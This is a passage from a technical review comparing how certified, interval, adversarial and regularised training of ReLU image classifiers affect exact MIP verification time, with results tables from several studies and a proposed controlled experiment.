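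The two networks are about equally robust, so a difference in the number of attackable images can't explain much of the gap. But the certified network misclassifies about twice as many unperturbed images.

According to an appendix, the adversarially trained network also had an L1 penalty, with a weight of about 0.0016 on the first layer and 0.0031 on the others. The comparison is therefore between certified training and adversarial training with an L1 penalty. Adversarial training alone would probably have done far worse, as it did in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues.

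Not every certified training method speeds up exact verification. The semidefinite-trained network of Raghunathan and colleagues took 312 seconds per image to verify, with timeouts accounting for roughly 197 of those seconds. On average, 298 of its 500 ReLUs were unstable. The semidefinite verifier found proofs for 372 test images on which the MIP solver timed out.

An adversarially trained network can also be quick to verify. One such network, fully connected with two layers of 200 neurons and trained with an L1 penalty on its first layer, took 3.69 seconds per image, and the solver reached a definite result for every test image. That is almost as fast as the certified convolutional network, but the fully connected network has a twelfth as many ReLUs and a much higher error on unperturbed images (4.02%). It was also trained at ε = 0.15, which is 1.5 times the radius that the solver checked.

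### Pushing the ReLU boundaries away

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, compared more training methods under one MIP solver. Their own method starts from the fact that a ReLU network is affine on each linear region, and that a region ends where some ReLU's input reaches zero. If $v_j \cdot x + a_j$ is the input to ReLU $j$ according to the affine formula that holds around $x$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest boundary is

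$$d_B(x) = \min_j \frac{|v_j \cdot x + a_j|}{\|v_j\|_1},$$

where distance means the largest change in any coordinate. If $d_B(x)$ is at least ε, no ReLU switches inside the ball and the margin is linear there. In the original two-neuron network, both ReLU inputs are zero at the centre of the ball, so $d_B = 0$. In the stable variant both are 2 and the weights sum to 2, so $d_B = 1$, exactly the radius.

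A similar formula gives a distance $d_D$ to the decision boundary, negative if the network misclassifies $x$. The training penalty is

$$\max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big),$$

in which $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are the distances beyond which it stops pushing. Like RS loss, it rewards stability, but it needs no interval bounds.

The table shows results for convolutional networks on the first 1,000 test images. The first number in each cell is the percentage of images that the network misclassifies or for which a search found a counterexample. The second is the percentage that neither the MIP solver, with 120 seconds per image, nor Wong and Kolter's bound decided.

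| Training | Digits, 0.1 | Clothing, 0.1 | Traffic signs, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0 / 26.0 | 96.0 / 4.0 | 63.0 / 36.5 | 91.0 / 9.0 |
| Adversarial | 3.0 / 97.0 | 21.5 / 51.5 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 36.0 |
| Wong and Kolter's | 4.4 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 0.0 | 36.1 / 0.5 | 46.6 / 1.4 |
| Region penalty | 6.0 / 0.0 | 33.2 / 0.4 | 49.5 / 0.1 | 57.5 / 3.5 |
| Region penalty and adversarial | 3.6 / 0.0 | 26.6 / 4.1 | 38.3 / 0.1 | 47.9 / 6.3 |

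Certified training leaves the fewest images undecided on three of the four datasets. The region penalty leaves nearly as few without putting an output bound in the loss, and both leave far fewer than adversarial training. On the network of Tjeng and colleagues, the solver left only 3% of images undecided, far below the share in the adversarial row for digits. Their time limit was ten times longer, but the L1 penalty probably explains more of the difference.

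Croce and colleagues also timed the MIP solver alone on digit classifiers. For 1,000 images, it needed almost 2,000 minutes on the ordinary network and between 35 and 79 minutes, or two to five seconds per image, on networks trained with the region penalty. The first figure is close to the maximum possible under the time limit of 120 seconds per image, so the reported speed-up of about 50 times is a lower bound. Strengthening the penalty beyond a certain point made verification slower again, which Croce and colleagues attribute to a loss of robustness.

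### Interval-trained networks under a MIP solver

Gowal and colleagues ran Gurobi on interval-trained networks for up to ten minutes per image. They report error rates rather than solve times, but these rates show how many images were left for the solver. The table's "left over" column gives the percentage of images on which the attack failed and interval bounds did not prove robustness.

| Dataset and ε | Wrong or attackable | Proved by intervals | Left over | Proved by the solver |
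|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.11 | 97.08 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 3.90 | 95.47 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.12 | 91.79 | 2.09 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 10.34 | 84.99 | 4.67 | 0.13 |
| Street-view numbers, 0.01 | 32.46 | 60.65 | 6.89 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.09 | 44.12 | 10.79 | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.23 | 31.56 | 3.21 | 0.48 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, fewer than 1% of images need an exact solver, and the solver proves most of those robust. At ε = 0.4, it proves almost none of the images sent to it robust. The rest either have counterexamples that the attack missed or exceeded the time limit. Gowal and colleagues report timeouts only for Wong and Kolter's method, so it is unclear how often each happened.

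For adversarially trained networks with the same three architectures, the solver could not improve on the trivial bound, which counts every image as an error. The difference is large but hard to express as a ratio of solving times. Interval training doesn't make exact verification practical for every network. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on downscaled ImageNet images and certified it using only interval bounds, because an exact solver was too slow.

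### Penalties aimed at the solver

The most detailed timings come from Tsay (April 2026), who trained small regression networks to imitate standard test functions. Tsay then used Gurobi to find each network's lowest output over its whole input domain, allowing 1,800 seconds and eight processor cores per problem. The experiments compare L1, L2 and RS loss with Tsay's own penalties on interval width, stability and the relaxation gap.

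The table covers the Ackley function of two variables, which has many local minima, and a network with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. All penalties have a weight of 0.001. The last column is the test error relative to training without a penalty, averaged over three functions.

| Penalty | Unstable ReLUs | Relaxation gap | Nodes | Time (s) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 778 | over 2.5 million | over 1,800 | 1.00 |
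| RS loss | 122 | 760 | over 2.6 million | over 1,800 | 1.00 |
| L2 | 117 | 49 | 1,934,706 | 968 | 97 |
| L1 | 102 | 32 | 1,250,287 | 901 | 352 |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 0.00 | 59,792 | 74.3 | 2.17 |
| Stability | 83 | 3.54 | 33,285 | 35.7 | 1.34 |
| Width | 67 | 1.78 | 3,712 | 2.46 | 1.75 |
| Width and gap | 64 | 0.00 | 25 | 0.20 | 3.75 |

The gap penalty nearly closes the average gap but leaves every ReLU unstable, so the solver still visits about 60,000 nodes. Adding the width penalty cuts this to 25 nodes. With RS loss, the solver timed out at all three loss weights that Tsay tried, probably because the loss's gradient vanishes on wide intervals.

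L1's very poor results here are not directly comparable with those of the other methods, because the penalty weights are on different scales. Tsay's width and stability penalties are averages over neurons, whereas the L1 penalty is a sum over every weight and bias. This network has 2,701 such parameters, so a penalty weight of 0.001 on the sum equals 2.7 on the average, and the networks trained with L1 became very inaccurate as a result. Even at a penalty weight of 0.0001, L1 raised the error 33-fold, and the solver needed 1,304 seconds. Tsay did not try smaller penalty weights, although Plate and colleagues had found a large speed-up at a thousandth of that weight.

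The results differ when the networks compared are of equal quality. In a second experiment, networks predicted the range of costs from opening some of 50 possible facilities, and Gurobi then chose which facilities to open. The results for networks with five hidden layers were as follows.

| Penalty | Weight | Prediction loss (× 100) | Unstable ReLUs | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.06 | 125 | 702 |
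| L1 | 0.0001 | 2.87 | 104 | 0.61 |
| Width | 0.01 | 2.86 | 19 | 0.19 |

Both penalties made the network slightly more accurate. L1 alone made the problem more than a thousand times faster to solve, and the width penalty made it three times faster than L1 did. On the three-layer network, the width penalty was five times faster than L1 at equal quality. An L1 penalty of 0.01 gave the fastest three-layer solve, at 0.03 seconds, but only because the network had collapsed to a nearly constant function.

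The ranking also depends on the test function. For a smoother function with a few peaks, at a weight of 0.0001, the five-layer network took 0.89 seconds with L2 and 2.11 seconds with the width penalty.

The width penalty increased training time modestly, to about 1.7 times that of ordinary training on five layers, compared with 1.25 times for L1. With the gap penalty, training took almost ten times as long as ordinary training.

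The width penalty uses the same interval arithmetic as certified training, but it is not certified training, because it involves no class label, margin or ball around each training input, and its value does not bound the worst-case loss. The solver's task was also harder than verification, since it had to find the exact minimum over a whole domain and not just its sign. Tsay's results are good evidence that narrower intervals make MIP faster, but they can't show whether training on a bound for the output narrows the hidden intervals enough to have the same effect.

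### Times on graphics processors

The newer losses have no comparable MIP timings because their designers use specialised branch-and-bound tools, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes. Time limits vary even within one paper. For example, Mao and colleagues gave MN-BaB 1,000 seconds per image for their main results on propagation tightness and 200 seconds elsewhere.

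Müller and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs after interval training and SABR, but comparable published counts for TAPS and MTL-IBP seem to be missing.

The share of images left undecided gives a rough idea of verification time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the 3.19% left undecided on SABR's CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 would alone add about 32 seconds to the mean time per image. The 0.13% left undecided on the interval-trained network at ε = 8/255 would add 1.3 seconds. The two radii differ, so the ratio of these times isn't a fair comparison of the training methods.

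*Veriphi* (2026) reports verification times from 0.15 seconds per image at ε = 0.01 to 0.24 seconds at ε = 0.10 on an A100 graphics processor, but it breaks them down by radius, not by training method. On MNIST at ε = 0.08, interval training gave 78% verified accuracy, 15 points more than adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.001, adversarial training gave 94% and interval training almost nothing. The near-zero result must reflect how those particular networks were trained, because other interval-trained networks have about 56% certified accuracy at 2/255, a radius nearly eight times larger, and each of those proofs also covers the smaller ball.

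Liu and colleagues report that their consistency training speeds up verification by up to 450%. They compared it with RS loss and adversarial training, so this figure doesn't show where certified training ranks.

### Certified training against L1

No published experiment seems to have used the same MIP solver to compare verification times for one classifier trained with a certified loss and again with ordinary training plus only L1 regularization. The closest evidence comes from comparing separate results for the small convolutional digit classifier, all obtained with Gurobi on eight processors at ε = 0.1.

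The adversarially trained network with L1 from Xiao and colleagues took about 101 seconds to verify under a shorter time limit, which agrees fairly well with Tjeng and colleagues' result. Both networks took about 30 to 40 times longer to verify than the certified one. With pruning and RS loss, Xiao and colleagues reduced their time to 5.5 seconds. Certified training clearly beat L1 on this architecture, but a combination of techniques that need less computation came within a factor of two of its verification time.

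This estimate comes from one small architecture and one certified training method. No such comparison exists for interval training, SABR or MTL-IBP. Tsay's second experiment also suggests that a carefully tuned L1 penalty can provide most of the available speed-up, at least for regression.

The two categories overlap. Kaulen and colleagues tune an L1 penalty as part of every certified method they compare, because it has helped certified training before. Both the penalty and the certified training could therefore contribute to a fast proof on one of those networks.

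### What else differs between the networks

Running an attack before the solver can affect the results as much as the training method does. On the ordinary digit classifier of Croce and colleagues, the MIP solver alone found counterexamples for about 1% of images within 120 seconds, and adding attacks raised this to 74%. When an attack runs first, a fragile network can appear quick to verify. Their ordinary clothing classifier left only 4% of images undecided because the other 96% were already misclassified or successfully attacked. Mean verification time over all test images combines these quick failures with actual proofs of robustness.

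The true margin is harder to control. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) suggests that verification is easier if the network is robust by a large margin and the relaxation represents that margin accurately, and its training method is designed to achieve both. Training at a larger ε than the test radius, as Gowal and colleagues did for their best digit classifiers, probably has a similar effect because it pushes counterexamples further outside the test ball. The raw margin is a poor measure of verification difficulty because rescaling the weights changes the margin but not the difficulty. Rescaling doesn't affect the distance to the nearest counterexample, which a MIP solver can compute on small networks.

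When Tjeng and colleagues varied the radius ε for the certified digit classifier, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply just beyond 0.102. It did not jump for the semidefinite network or the small adversarial one. A comparison at ε = 0.12 might therefore favour the certified network much less than one at 0.1.

Gowal and colleagues prefer larger networks for interval training because they think it strongly limits what a network can represent. Larger networks take longer to verify even when the search is trivial. A certified digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, ten times as many as the small one, needed only eight nodes on average but took 46 seconds per image. Most of that time probably went into computing bounds. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same networks if one timed only the search and the other timed the whole run.

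Verification time also depends on the solver, so a speed-up measured with one solver may not carry over to another. On the small certified network, replacing Gurobi with the open-source solver Cbc raised the mean verification time from 3.52 to 18.92 seconds. With GLPK, another open-source solver, the mean rose to 35.78 seconds, and almost 4% of images timed out.

### A fair experiment

A direct test would vary the loss and the weight penalty independently. It would compare ordinary training, adversarial training, Wong and Kolter's method, pure interval training and one combined loss such as MTL-IBP, each with and without an L1 penalty. Adversarial training with Tsay's width penalty, recomputed for the ball around each image, would be a useful addition because it narrows intervals without bounding the margin. The test could start with the small convolutional digit classifier, since the older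 timings are for it, but it also needs a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, because interval bounds settle far fewer images there.

The procedure could run as follows:

1. Give every method the same tuning budget, including the strength of L1 and the training radius, and choose settings on images held out from the test set.
2. Compare networks with nearly equal standard accuracy and nearly equal accuracy under a strong attack. Where no match exists, compare whole fronts of accuracy against solver time.
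3. Train at least five networks per setting from different random starts.
4. Run the same attack on every network. Keep the images that all the networks in a comparison classify correctly and on which the attack fails, and report the share dropped for each network.
5. Use one MIP encoding, one procedure for computing bounds, one solver version and the same number of processors.
6. Record the time for bounds, the search time, the nodes, the unstable ReLUs and the bound at the root. For a subset of images, also compute the distance to the nearest counterexample.
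7. Plot the share of images settled against time, and treat a timeout as a lower limit on the time instead of averaging it in as though the solver had finished.

Steps 2 and 4 conflict a little. If the methods fail on different images, keeping only the shared images leaves an easier set, so it's worth reporting each network's own set too.

Exact verification time is manageable for small networks. At the speeds Tjeng and colleagues measured, verifying 1,000 images would take about an hour for the certified classifier and 38 hours for the adversarially trained one with L1. The adversarially trained classifier without L1 would need a smaller sample, since most of its images would reach the time limit.

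If certified training without L1 still gave faster proofs than adversarial training with L1 at equal accuracy, the output bound in the loss would be speeding up proofs in a way that smaller weights do not. If the width penalty then closed the remaining gap, narrow hidden intervals would be the likelier explanation. Running a GPU verifier on the same images would show whether the ranking of training methods depends on MIP.
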